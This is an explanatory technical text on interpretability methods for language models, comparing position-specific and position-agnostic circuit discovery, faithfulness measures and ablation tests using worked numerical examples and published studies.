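Attribution scores rank edges but do not determine how many to keep, so a researcher comparing position-specific and position-agnostic circuits has to build circuits of many sizes from each ranking and test them all. Haklay and colleagues did this and found that position-specific circuits reach high faithfulness with far fewer edges. Some of that advantage follows from how the two kinds of circuit are defined, but how much is unclear from the published results.

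### Building a circuit from ranked edges

The simplest approach, keeping the N edges with the largest absolute scores, often leaves no complete path from the input to the output. Haklay and colleagues therefore search greedily back from the output, using a method adapted from Hanna and colleagues. At each of N steps, they add the strongest edge that leads into the circuit so far. They then remove any nodes with no path from the input.

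Consider a graph with seven edges:

| Edge | Absolute score |
|---|---|
| A to output | 9 |
| D to B | 8 |
| Input to D | 6 |
| E to A | 5 |
| Input to A | 3 |
| B to output | 2 |
| Input to E | 0.5 |

The three highest-scoring edges do not form a complete path, because A has no input and B has no connection to the output. The greedy search adds "A to output" first, then "E to A" and "input to A". It cannot reach the strong edge from D to B until it adds the weak edge from B to the output at the fourth step. The final circuit has only two edges when N is 3, 4 or 5, because the clean-up removes the unfinished branches, and five edges when N is 6. The size of the final circuit can therefore be well below N, and it can jump when a branch connects to the input.

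In the position-specific graph, the search can move to an earlier position only by adding a cross-position edge. For example, in the Mary and John prompt, an edge at "store" can enter the circuit only if the circuit already contains a route from "store" to the final position. A position-agnostic search has no such restriction. It adds each connection at all 14 positions, even those with no route to the answer.

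### Reading a faithfulness curve

A faithfulness curve plots the faithfulness of circuits against their size. A higher curve means that circuits of the same size preserve more of the behaviour, and a curve further to the left means that smaller circuits reach the same faithfulness. Researchers often reduce the curve to one number by choosing a target. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests circuits of 30 to 300 edges and then circuits of 20 larger sizes, and selects the smallest one with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

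The faithfulness target can decide which circuit looks smaller. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in a standard model and an adversarially trained model, each of which has 32,491 position-agnostic edges. The standard model needs fewer edges to reach 70% faithfulness, and the two tie at 80–85%. At 90%, the standard model needs 4,000 edges and the other needs 1,000, and at 95% they need 16,000 and 2,000. The standard model still scores better on area under the whole curve, 0.87 to 0.60, despite needing eight times as many edges at 95%. A claim that one kind of circuit is ten times smaller than another therefore means little without the faithfulness level used for the comparison.

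Haklay and colleagues measure faithfulness in two ways. Soft faithfulness is the usual ratio of the circuit's task score to the full model's. The task score is the logit difference for IOI and the difference in probability between valid and invalid years for Greater-Than. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts where the circuit and the full model have the same top token. The two measures can disagree, as in this invented IOI example:

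| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Soft faithfulness | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 18 | 14 | 13 | | |
| Circuit 1 | 15 | 12 | 16 | 75% | No |
| Circuit 2 | 12.2 | 12 | 10 | 5% | Yes |

Circuit 1 keeps most of the preference for "Mary" over "John" but would output "the". Circuit 2 gives the right answer by a tiny margin. Under hard faithfulness, a circuit also fails on a prompt if its answer differs from the full model's, even when both are correct. For example, the full model might complete a year with "42" and the circuit with "45", where both years are valid.

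Haklay and colleagues consider hard faithfulness closer to the model's behaviour and use it for their main results. They kept only IOI prompts that the model answers correctly, so hard faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy on those prompts. This removed few prompts for GPT-2 small, which is right on 92.5% of ABBA prompts and 87.1% of BABA prompts. Llama-3-8B is right on only 71.7% and 73.4%, so more than a quarter of its prompts were removed, and its circuits describe only how it handles the prompts it gets right.

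### The results on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B

Haklay and colleagues compared the methods in four settings, each time using 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to test them.

| Model | Task | Replacement values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Greater-Than | Same prompt with "01" as the end of the start year |
| GPT-2 small | IOI | Prompt with three unrelated names |
| Llama-3-8B | IOI | Prompt with three unrelated names |
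| Llama-3-8B | Winobias | Averages over 16 prompts of mixed types |

In all four, position-specific circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-agnostic ones. On Greater-Than, Haklay and colleagues report "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges". They publish curves but no table of sizes, so exact ratios are not available for any task. The size axis is logarithmic. For most of the GPT-2 small results, its labels run from 32 to 131,072 edges, each 8 times the last. For most of the Llama-3-8B results, they run from 2,048 to about 8.4 million, each 16 times the last. Even a small horizontal gap between curves is therefore a large difference in edges.

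The choice of schema mattered less than whether the circuit's edges were position-specific. On Greater-Than, the schema Claude wrote with the saliency mask did about as well as the hand-written one. The schema Claude wrote without the mask gave less faithful circuits than the one with the mask at small sizes, but more faithful circuits at large sizes.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits from automatic and hand-written schemas had similar faithfulness, and the differences between schemas were even smaller in some repeat runs. For Llama-3-8B, the slight advantage of Claude's schemas is uncertain because the appendix reports no significant difference across all three runs. Every schema still outperformed the position-agnostic method in those runs, so that result is more certain.

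### Small circuits that reverse the answer

The Winobias curves have an unusual shape. In a typical prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model must say who "she" refers to. The right answer is "doctor" and the stereotyped answer is "nurse". Llama-3-8B gives the stereotyped answer on 64.8% of these prompts and the right one on 34.5%. Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts where the stereotype led the model to the wrong answer, so a faithful circuit has to output "nurse" in this example.

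As the circuits grow, soft faithfulness first falls well below zero and then rises. A negative score means that the circuit prefers the profession that the full model does not. Suppose the full model gives "doctor" a logit of 14 and "nurse" 16, for a task score of −2. If a small circuit gives them 15 and 13, its task score is 2 and its soft faithfulness is −100%. Near the low point, the circuits often output the right answer, although the full model got all of these prompts wrong. The stereotyped answer becomes more common as the circuits get larger. The dip appears with every schema and in every run, and is deeper for position-specific circuits.

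Haklay and colleagues suggest that the circuits contain components that affect both answers, but they did not examine these components. The search may also contribute because it ranks edges by absolute score, so an edge that supports "doctor" can enter as early as an equally strong edge that supports "nurse". If the strongest edges support "doctor" and many weaker ones support "nurse", a small circuit will contain mostly edges that support "doctor". A small circuit runs with most of the model ablated, so its answer may never exist as an intermediate result in the full model. The result therefore does not show that the full model works out the right answer and a separate mechanism then overrides it.

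The dip also makes it risky to judge a circuit by its size alone. A researcher who stopped at a fixed number of edges could study a circuit that does the opposite of what the model does. On this task, the hand-written schema gave the best scores for the top prediction, and its curve had roughly the same shape as the others but was shifted towards smaller sizes. At some fixed sizes, the schemas' scores could therefore differ greatly just because their circuits were at different stages of the same dip.

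### How the position-agnostic circuits were counted

Haklay and colleagues report the average number of edges per prompt for their position-specific circuits, but do not state how they counted edges in the position-agnostic ones. The counting method affects how much of the reduction in edges could come from choosing edges separately at each position.

The invented position-agnostic circuit described earlier has 200 connections and 30 heads. On a 12-token prompt, its position-specific version is smallest when each connection matters at only one position and each head needs only one cross-position edge. It then has 230 edges.

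| Count of the position-agnostic circuit | Edges | Relative to 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Each connection once | 200 | 0.9 times |
| Each connection at every position | 2,400 | 10 times |
| The same, with all cross-position edges of its heads | 9,420 | 41 times |

If Haklay and colleagues counted each connection once, deciding separately at each position whether to keep a connection cannot explain any of the reduction in circuit size. Merging the positions of any position-specific circuit gives a position-agnostic circuit with no more connections than the original had edges. The reduction would then have to come from choosing better connections, or from leaving out connections at positions where they do harm, which merging would restore. These explanations are hard to reconcile with a gap of orders of magnitude, because ignoring positions replaced only about a sixth of the highest-ranked edges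 on IOI.

They more likely counted every position. They describe a position-agnostic circuit as one that must include the same edges at all positions, and they plot both kinds of circuit on one axis. For GPT-2 small, that axis extends to four times the 32,491 edges in the position-agnostic graph. It is unclear whether they also counted all the cross-position edges, which in the example would raise the possible saving from a factor of 10 to 41. Their code is public, so readers can check the counting there before quoting a ratio of sizes.

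Under any of these counts, separate decisions alone would not explain a saving of 100 times or more, at least for a circuit with these proportions. The position-specific search would also have to choose better connections.

### Separating the two sources of the gain

A position-specific circuit can be smaller because it drops edges at positions where they do nothing. This gain is almost guaranteed if the researcher counts both circuits in the same edges, because a search with positions only needs to find some edges to remove. The search may also choose better edges because its scores do not cancel across positions, which would help even if the final circuit had to keep those edges at every position.

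Haklay and colleagues changed both things at once. A controlled experiment would combine each ranking with each kind of decision. The invented edges A, B and C from the discussion of cancellation show what could happen. On a four-token prompt, A contributes 10 and −9 at the first two positions, B contributes 2 at every position, and C contributes 5 at the first position only. If effects add up, the full model's score is 14. The table gives the number of position-specific edges a circuit needs to reach 90% of that score:

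| Ranking | One decision for all positions | Separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| By the sum over positions | 8 | 5 |
| By the largest effect at one position | 12 | 7 |

If edges are ranked by summed effect and each is kept or dropped at all positions together, the circuit keeps B and C everywhere, for a total of eight edges and a score of 13. If the decision is made separately at each position, the circuit can drop C at three positions where C has no effect. Ranking by largest effect gives worse results in both columns because it adds A first, and A's two effects nearly cancel.

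The published comparison is between the top-left cell, with 8 edges, and the bottom-right cell, with 7. From those two numbers alone, positions appear to help slightly, but the full table shows a substantial gain from separate decisions and a loss from the ranking.

Ranking with positions could also help if A's negative effect depends on components outside the circuit and disappears once they are ablated. A circuit that keeps only A at all four positions then scores 10, or 71% of the full model. The summed ranking starts with B, which gives 57%, and needs eight edges to pass 70%. Experiments on real models are therefore needed to show whether ranking with positions helps.

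To run the control, a researcher would calculate position-specific scores, rank each connection by its largest absolute score at any position, and build a circuit that keeps the chosen connections at all positions. Comparing this circuit with the standard position-agnostic one isolates the effect of ranking, while comparing it with the position-specific one shows the effect of deciding separately at each position whether to keep a connection. The missing fourth circuit would choose connections by the summed ranking, then remove each one at the positions where its score is low. All four circuits need the same test prompts, replacement values and method of counting edges.

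The last point includes cross-position edges. If the tied circuits keep all of these edges and the count includes them, the gain from separate decisions will combine two savings, one from dropping connections at some positions and one from dropping pairs of positions inside the heads. Reporting within-position and cross-position edges separately would show the size of each saving.

### Free choices and longer descriptions

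A position-specific search also has more ways to fit the data. On Greater-Than, there are 423,588 edges to keep or remove, compared with 32,491 in the position-agnostic graph. Haklay and colleagues tested their circuits on new prompts, which guards against fitting particular names or years. But the new prompts came from the same templates, so a circuit that relies on their layout would still pass.

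Position-agnostic circuits are easier to test on different templates because they apply to any prompt. A position-specific circuit first needs a schema that assigns the new tokens to the old spans. Such an assignment may not exist if the order of the roles changes, as it does between ABBA and BABA prompts.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests position-agnostic IOI circuits from GPT-2 small on variants of the task they were not found on. With EAP, the circuit found on ABBA prompts had a faithfulness of −0.12 on ABBA prompts and 0.20 on BABA prompts. The circuit found on BABA prompts scored −0.25 on ABBA prompts and 0.12 on BABA prompts. Both circuits were unfaithful on both templates, and both did better on BABA prompts, so a close fit to their own template does not explain the low scores. Only circuits that work well on their own template can show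 whether adding positions makes them transfer worse.

A circuit with fewer edges can also need a longer description. Choosing 200 connections out of 32,491 takes about 1,750 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing 2,000 position-specific edges out of 423,588 takes about 18,300 bits. If the 200 connections touch 30 heads, they expand to 9,420 edges on a 12-token prompt, so the circuit with the shorter description has almost five times as many edges. A position-specific circuit described in 1,750 bits could have at most about 135 edges.

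This calculation treats every selection of edges as equally likely. Real circuits have patterns, so a phrase such as "at both occurrences of the subject" can describe many position-specific edges at once. A schema also adds to the description, since the reader needs to know what the spans are. Still, the calculation shows why an edge count is a poor measure of how much a person has to understand. The position-specific circuit locates computation more exactly but takes more information to write down.

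### Circuits in Mamba with and without positions

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran the same scoring method with position-specific and position-agnostic edges on a 48-layer, 370-million-parameter version of Mamba, a recurrent network. Their prompts name three people and then repeat two of the names, so the model should answer with the third, which it does about 96% of the time.

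The position-agnostic graph has one node for each layer, plus an input node and an output node. Each node has an edge to every later one, which makes 1,225 edges. The example prompt has 20 tokens, including a start marker, so the position-specific graph has 24,500 edges. None of these edges connect different positions, because information moves between tokens inside the layers.

For the position-agnostic circuit, edges were scored with EAP-IG and sorted, and a binary search was used to find the smallest number that gave at least 85% accuracy. The position-specific circuit was found without the sum over positions, again aiming for 85%. Binary search assumes that accuracy rises as edges are added, but the Winobias results show that it doesn't always.

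Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not give the total size of either circuit. They show the position-agnostic circuit as a grid of dots and list many of the position-specific edges in words. The listed edges of the input node, layer 0 and layer 39 total about 530, or 2.2% of the graph. The full position-specific circuit is larger because other layers also connect to one another.

The listed edges involve only about 124 different connections between nodes. Keeping those connections at all 20 positions would take about 2,480 edges, nearly five times as many as the circuit uses. This gives a rough estimate of the edges saved by deciding separately at each position. The difference does not come from the ranking, because both counts use the same connections. The estimate does not cover faithfulness, since Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not test the larger circuit.

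Much of the saving is also predictable from the prompts. Nearly all the listed edges are at the five name positions. Each corrupted prompt changes only names, so the input node's output does not change at the other 15 positions, and its edges there score exactly zero.

The position-specific circuit could have been smaller. It contained 13 edges that carried layer 39's output at positions other than the last, and removing all of them by hand lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest that these edges were mostly spurious or that other parts of the model compensated for their loss. The position-agnostic circuit also had unnecessary edges. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso divided each of its layers into smaller parts and ran ACDC on it, most of the edges that ACDC removed had been harming performance. The resulting circuit was right on 88% of new prompts.

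### Later uses of the method

No one appears to have independently replicated the size comparison. The closest work from 2026 either uses positions throughout or stops before building a circuit.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* applies PEAP to models that grade text, and reports circuits that are faithful and remain stable when the data or the wording of the instructions changes. This is evidence that the method works on a task outside the original three, but it doesn't show that separating positions made the circuits smaller. The scoring also had to be changed, because corrupting the prompt should raise the rating in some prompt pairs and lower it in others. Adding the signed scores over prompts would have cancelled real effects, even with positions kept separate.

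Bayat Makou and colleagues scored edges at each position in five Pythia models but left position-specific circuit discovery to future work. On their copying task, the similarity between scores for rare and common tokens was 0.949 to 0.982 with positions kept separate and 0.948 to 0.987 with signed scores summed across positions, so separating positions barely changed the similarity. They did not measure whether it would have changed the number of edges needed for a faithful circuit.

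## Which components appear necessary

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the model does worse without it. To test this, an experimenter ablates the component, leaves the rest of the model intact, runs the clean prompt and measures the drop in performance, such as a fall in logit difference or accuracy.

An experimenter can ablate a component at one token position or at all of them. Ablating head 9.9 at END shows whether the model depends on the head's output there, while ablating it at all 14 positions of the Mary and John prompt shows whether the model depends on the head anywhere. A component can look necessary in one test and unnecessary in the other. Even when it looks necessary in both, ablating it at all positions does not show what it does or where.

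### One head with two functions

In the Docstring task, head 1.4 does two different jobs. To predict "client" after the final "param", the model has to match the "run" in the documentation with the "run" in the function's definition.

Head 1.4 supplies information for both sides of this match. At the comma after "run" in the definition, it attends mostly to the tokens just before and copies the identity of "run" to the comma. Head 2.0 then moves it to "client". At the final "param", head 1.4 behaves as an induction head, attending to "run", the word that followed the previous "param", and copying it. The two heads that produce the answer now have "run" in both their query at the final "param" and their key at "client", so they attend to "client" and copy it.

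"A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer" separated head 1.4's two jobs by replacing each head's output at one position at a time, using several kinds of corrupted prompt. Changing the arguments in the function definition showed that head 1.4 mattered at the comma, and changing the arguments in the docstring showed that it mattered at the final "param".

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the same task without separating edges by token position. One run kept 34 of the model's 1,377 edges and recovered head 1.4, but they acknowledge that the head's two functions cannot be inferred from ACDC's output. Even if the graph connects head 1.4 to two later heads, it could be computing one thing that both use. Their corrupted prompts also changed the definition and the documentation together, so each ablation removed the information for both functions.

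Positions were left out for speed, because ACDC tests edges one at a time and the prompts are long. On a 40-token prompt, splitting the 1,377 edges by position would give 55,080, even without cross-position edges.

Head 1.4 looks necessary whether or not the evaluation distinguishes positions, so the risk is mislabelling the head's role rather than missing the head. In a follow-up, the researchers who discovered the circuit examined the head on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data and found further behaviours. They also built 120 code prompts on which it acts as an induction head, and forced its attention onto the start marker at one position at a time. Doing this at the position where the model had to predict the repeated text cut the share of correct top predictions from 93% to 25%. At every other position, the probability of the correct token fell by less than five percentage points.

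### A search split by position

Conmy and colleagues also describe an ACDC run that did use positions, from a project by Mathwin and colleagues on how GPT-2 small chooses a pronoun. In a prompt such as "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", the next word should be "she". The corrupted prompts begin with "That person" and so give no clue to gender.

The graph had separate nodes for "Sarah", "is", "person", "isn" and "'t", and one shared set of nodes for all the other tokens. This kept the search manageable but required choosing in advance which tokens would get their own nodes.

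The resulting circuit has three steps:

1. At "Sarah", head 0.4 and the first MLP block process the name.
2. At "is", heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend back to the name and bring in information about it, which MLP 7 processes further.
3. At the end of the prompt, heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and write the pronoun to the output.

Surprisingly, the model collects the gender information at "is", a word with no gender, and reads it from there. MLP 7 at "is" has more incoming edges than any other node in the circuit. Mathwin and colleagues then checked the attention patterns in an unablated run and found that heads 4.3 and 6.0 did attend to the name, and heads 9.7 and 10.9 to "is". Patching the intermediate nodes further supported this account.

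A position-agnostic search might well have found MLP 7, but it could not have located it at the "is" position. Conmy and colleagues do not report such a search for this task, so it is unknown whether the list of components would also have changed.

### Small effects at many positions

Testing single positions can also hide a component. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied temporal preference in a Qwen model using prompts that describe a goal, such as cooking dinner for the family, and ask whether it is short-term or long-term. They paired each prompt with one that has the opposite answer and kept the 160 pairs that the model classified correctly.

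The researchers patched the combined output of all the attention heads in a layer, first at one position at a time and then at all 34 positions together. At the final position, layers 24, 26 and 30 had the strongest effects, each recovering about a third of the original preference for the correct answer. Layer 18 did not stand out. When they patched all 34 positions together, layer 18 joined those three at the top. They attribute this to layer 18 contributing at several positions, by amounts too small to notice separately.

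Suppose layer 18 writes information about the goal at the five tokens of "short-term or long-term", and a later head at the final position attends equally to all five. If patching all five tokens recovers 25% of the preference, patching only one recovers about 5%. With a margin of error of six points, none of the five single-token results would differ reliably from zero, but the combined result would.

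The explanation is plausible for layer 18 because the same study found that information at those five tokens influences the answer in layers 12 to 26. But the evidence is thin, because Rios-Sialer and colleagues mapped every layer at every position but describe the attention results in detail only for the final position, and they do not compare the all-position effect with the sum of the separate effects.

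The inference is weaker still for the MLP blocks. Layers 8 to 11 and layer 18 were prominent when patched at every position but not when patched at the final position. The researchers conclude that the effects must be spread over other positions, but a single large effect at one earlier token would produce the same two results.

There is a more basic problem with treating layer 18 as necessary. Rios-Sialer and colleagues inserted clean activations into a corrupted run, so they measured how much of the behaviour a layer can restore. A necessity test goes the other way and removes information from a clean run. The two can give opposite results when a behaviour depends on two components:

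| How the components combine | Ablate one in the clean run | Restore one in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | Full loss | No recovery |
| Either one is enough | No loss | Full recovery |

The result for layer 18 shows that its output can help restore the answer. Testing whether that output is necessary would require ablating it at all 34 positions of the clean prompt.

In a separate experiment on choices between sums of money at different dates, Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched in both directions. Ablating attention layers 21 and 24 did far more damage than restoring them repaired. The researchers attribute this difference to redundancy, but their table suggests that the model needs several components together. If the components were redundant, ablating one should do little damage, and restoring one should recover much of the behavior.

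Patching every position can produce misleading effects. In the Qwen study, layer 0 had very large effects, which the researchers excluded because patching that layer everywhere mostly reinserts the words of the clean prompt. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio-language models use tone of voice, found that swapping hidden states at the answer position moved the output in opposite directions for opposite swaps, as expected. Swapping them at all positions in the same layer also moved the output, but sometimes in the wrong direction. A large all-position effect therefore needs a check on its direction as well as its size.

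### Links between positions

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* instead distinguishes positions but not individual heads. Its prompts give Gemma-2 2B several worked examples, such as countries followed by their capitals, and then a new country whose capital it must supply. The nodes are the example inputs, the example outputs, the separators between them, and the query (the new input).

To ablate the link from position A to position B, the researchers replaced the keys and values that B received from A with those from a prompt of random words. Other positions still received A's clean keys and values. They did this in every layer and head at once, so the test shows whether B needs information from A but not which head carries it.

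They began with a simple hypothesis, which they call the parallel circuit. Each output reads its own input, and the final separator, where the model predicts the answer, reads all the outputs and the query. The examples do not exchange any information. The table gives the accuracy with ten examples, on 100 test prompts per task:

| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Final circuit | Links added between examples |
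|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% | Each output to all later outputs |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% | Each input to the next input, each output to the next output |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% | Same as for capitals |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% | Same as for capitals |
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | 96% | None |

The first two tasks clearly need more than the parallel circuit. On the past-tense task, the extra links raise accuracy by one prompt in 100. Ablating the links between inputs caused no statistically significant drop on the past-tense or sports task. The researchers had chosen the most accurate circuits, so some of their links are dispensable.

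On the capitals task, the links between inputs mattered. With three examples, the final circuit was right 79% of the time. Replacing the information passed from the earlier countries to the query with information from random words lowered accuracy to 58%, while using information from other countries left it at 80%. The query therefore depends on the earlier inputs being countries, but not on which countries they are.

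Here, "necessary" means necessary within the chosen circuit. The parallel circuit had 41% accuracy on ten examples. Adding links from each input to all later inputs raised this to 81%, while adding links from each output to all later inputs instead raised it to 82%. The researchers chose the input-to-input links because they create fewer paths to interpret. The full model has both sets, so losing one might do much less harm there than in a circuit that already lacks the other.

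Which components appear necessary also depends on the prompts. Ablating every link through the separators except the final one did little harm on the standard tasks. A harder version of the past-tense task used verbs such as "put", whose present and past forms are the same, in seven of the ten examples, so those examples fit copying equally well. The full model was still right 95% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 85% without the separator links, and the parallel circuit's accuracy fell to 56%.

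On these ambiguous prompts, they also started from a circuit with 90% accuracy and replaced the activations that the final separator reads from the examples. For the seven ambiguous examples, they substituted activations from a prompt with only ambiguous verbs, and accuracy did not change. Doing the same for the three informative examples reduced accuracy to 2%. When the substitutes for these three came from a prompt with only informative verbs, accuracy still fell to 46%, so the activations from the informative examples have to reflect the presence of the ambiguous ones.

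A later step assigned the links to heads using attribution scores. On the capitals task, head 1 in layer 12 carried information from the third country to the query, from one capital to the next, and from the capitals to the final separator. Ablating that head at every position would therefore disturb several kinds of link, much as ablating head 1.4 would in the Docstring model.

### Backup heads and redundancy

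Backup heads can compensate for an ablated component and make it look unnecessary, whichever positions the experimenter chooses. This happened when Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads. Those backup heads act at END, as the name movers do, so also ablating the name movers at the other 13 positions would not reveal the compensation.

Some of the compensation comes from the negative name mover heads, which lower the logit of the right answer in the intact model. They suppress a name that the model is already likely to predict, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a detailed study of one of these heads, attributes 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. The backup heads, by contrast, have no large negative effect in the intact model and begin to support the right answer only after the ablation.

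Suppose a name mover head adds 3 to the logit difference and a negative head responds by subtracting 1. Ablating the name mover removes both contributions, so it lowers the logit difference by 2 instead of 3. If a backup head then adds 1, the drop is only 1. No standard correction would recover the original 3, because the amount of compensation varies between heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation in the later layers of several models on ordinary training text and described it as imperfect and noisy.

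In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of what looks like compensation is already present in the intact model. They placed each ablation on a scale where +1 is a component's clean activation, −1 is its activation on a paired prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. As they moved a component along this scale, the contributions of many later components changed linearly. Of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach, seven responded linearly, and all seven opposed the component they were changing.

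Losses at two positions may not be comparable. Suppose a component's activation is 5 on the clean prompt and 1 on the paired prompt at one position, and 9 and 7 at another. On the same scale, where the clean activation is 1 and the paired activation is −1, zero ablation puts the first position at −1.5 and the second at −8, far outside the range between the two prompts. Replacing each activation with its value from the paired prompt puts both at −1. If zero ablation causes a greater loss at the second position, the reason may be that it moved the activation further on this scale.

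Redundancy can also occur between positions. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which two heads feed an MLP block that computes

output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

where x and y are the heads' outputs. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, and 0 if neither does. ACDC removed the first head it tested, because the second was enough, and then had to keep the second.

Suppose that ablating one head at either of two positions changes nothing, but ablating it at both reduces the model's output from 1 to 0. An all-position test correctly shows that the head is necessary, while testing each position separately does not. A position-specific ACDC search would keep one position and drop the other. Which one it keeps would depend on the search order.

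Wang and colleagues' minimality test removes other components before testing a given one. An experimenter can treat positions the same way, by ablating a head at one position and then measuring the additional loss from ablating it at a second.

### Comparing the two tests

The table shows ablation results for a hypothetical component that acts at two positions, in a model with a logit difference of 4. A loss of −4 means the ablation raises the logit difference by 4.

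| Role of the component | Loss at the first position | Loss at the second | Loss at both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs it only at the first | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| It does two jobs, and the model needs both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Its contributions add up | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Either position is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Its effects have opposite signs | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Another component takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
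| The ablation does not change its output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing a component at one position at a time gives a false negative when its contribution at either of two positions is enough for the task. It can also miss a component whose contributions add up over many positions, since a total loss of 4 spread evenly over 40 positions is only 0.1 at each. Testing only the final position, where attribution is often concentrated, will also miss a component that acts only at earlier positions.

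The all-position test gives a false negative when opposite effects cancel. Haklay and colleagues found the same problem in attribution scores. The all-position test also gives a loss of 4 in each of the first four rows, so it cannot distinguish a head with two jobs from a head with one.

Running both tests separates these cases. If the combined loss at both positions equals the sum of the separate losses, the effects add up, even when they have opposite signs. A combined loss greater than the sum suggests that one position can stand in for the other. If the combined loss is smaller than the sum, as in the second row, the model probably needs both positions for the same result, as the explanation of head 1.4 predicts.

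Neither test detects the components in the last two rows. Docstring head 0.2 probably belongs in the last row. Its discoverers think it marks the word after each "param", which head 1.4 needs in order to find "run". But every corrupted prompt in the main experiments also contains "param" in the same places, so replacing the head's output changes almost nothing. Detecting its role requires a corrupted prompt that changes "param", and detecting a component with a backup requires ablating the backup too.

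Showing that a head matters at only one position requires two results. For head 9.9, ablating it at END should reduce performance, and ablating it at the other 13 positions together should not. Testing those 13 positions separately would give weaker evidence, because it could miss small effects that add up or positions that can compensate for one another.

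## Comparing circuits reported under different conventions

An experimenter can test one component with and without token positions and compare the results directly. Published circuits rarely allow this, because different groups describe their circuits in different graphs and test them in different ways. A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Find out what each group specified and what it tested.
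2. Convert both circuits to the same graph.
3. Test both again with the same prompts, replacement values and metric.
4. Compare their sizes, scores and overlap.

### Finding out what each group specified

A published score can belong to a larger circuit than the one in the explanation. The discoverers of the Docstring circuit tested eight heads with all the connections among them. They also described a much smaller set of connections, but had no software for testing individual edges. Conmy and colleagues later rebuilt and tested both versions:

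| Version | Edges | KL divergence from full model | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Only the connections described | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 42% accuracy published by the circuit's discoverers is for the 464-edge version. Both versions favour a wrong argument name on average, and the 37 edges that make up the explanation do so more strongly. The edges in both versions are position-agnostic.

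For each circuit, a reader needs to find out the units (heads or edges), the token positions, the replacement values and how the researchers counted edges. Edge counts can differ slightly even for the same model. In one figure, Conmy and colleagues give GPT-2 small 32,923 edges instead of the usual 32,491. The extra 432 edges amount to three for each of the 144 heads, which fits a graph that also counts the links from a head's query, key and value to its output.

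### Converting both circuits to one graph

Suppose two groups study the same task on ten-token prompts. Circuit P has 20 position-specific edges, which come from 12 pairs of components. Circuit S has 15 position-agnostic edges, each from a different pair. The circuits share 10 pairs, which account for 17 of P's 20 edges. The example counts only within-position edges.

A researcher can drop P's positions, which leaves one edge for each of its 12 pairs. Alternatively, the researcher can expand S by copying its 15 edges to all ten positions, which gives 150 edges. A common measure of similarity is Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them:

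without positions: 10 ÷ (12 + 15 − 10) = 10/17 = 0.59

with positions: 17 ÷ (20 + 150 − 17) = 17/153 = 0.11

| | Without positions | With positions |
|---|---|---|
| Size of P | 12 | 20 |
| Size of S | 15 | 150 |
| Edges in both | 10 | 17 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Share of P's edges that are also in S | 83% | 85% |
| Share of S's edges that are also in P | 67% | 11% |

The overlap of 0.11 is low mostly because S is so large after the expansion. Even if S contained every edge in P, the overlap would be only 20 ÷ 150, or 0.13. The last two rows are more informative because they show that S contains most of P, as well as many edges at positions where P has none.

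Dropping P's positions loses the information about where each connection matters and adds edges to the circuit. Keeping 12 pairs at ten positions takes 120 edges, so the conversion restores 100 edges that were ablated in P. It can also make circuits that share no edges identical. If a third circuit used the same 12 pairs as P, but never at the same positions, its overlap with P would rise from 0 to 1.

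Expanding S preserves its behaviour, but the resulting 150 edges come from only 15 decisions about which edges to include. If the clean and corrupted prompts have the same first six tokens, 90 of the 150 edges have no effect under resample ablation. Removing them leaves S with 60 edges, and if P's edges are all at the last four positions, the overlap rises to 17 ÷ 63, or 0.27. Counting cross-position edges would add 165 edges to S for every head it contains.

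A researcher could instead score S's edges at each position and remove those with scores near zero. This would make the size comparison fairer but create a new circuit that needs its own test. If both circuits are position-specific but use different spans, the researcher can convert them to token-level edges on the same prompts. That conversion also hides the original decisions, because one choice about a four-token span becomes four within-position edges.

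### Testing both circuits again

P's published score no longer applies once P has lost its positions. The most useful comparison needs three scores from the same test: P with its positions, P without them, and S. Suppose these are 80%, 65% and 78%. P as published is then about as faithful as S, but it is less faithful than S when both circuits keep their connections at every position. Comparing only the first and last scores would hide this difference.

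Published scores can't replace this test. Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87% for the IOI circuit. Conmy and colleagues' version used edges instead of heads, ignored positions and was tested on prompts from one template instead of 15. Its logit difference was 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11. The eight-point gap can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

If the circuits' faithfulness scores differ, the researcher can use the original edge rankings to build each circuit at several sizes and compare them at equal faithfulness. Without the rankings, the researcher can report each circuit's size and score but can't say which method needs fewer edges to reach the same faithfulness.

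### Interpreting overlap

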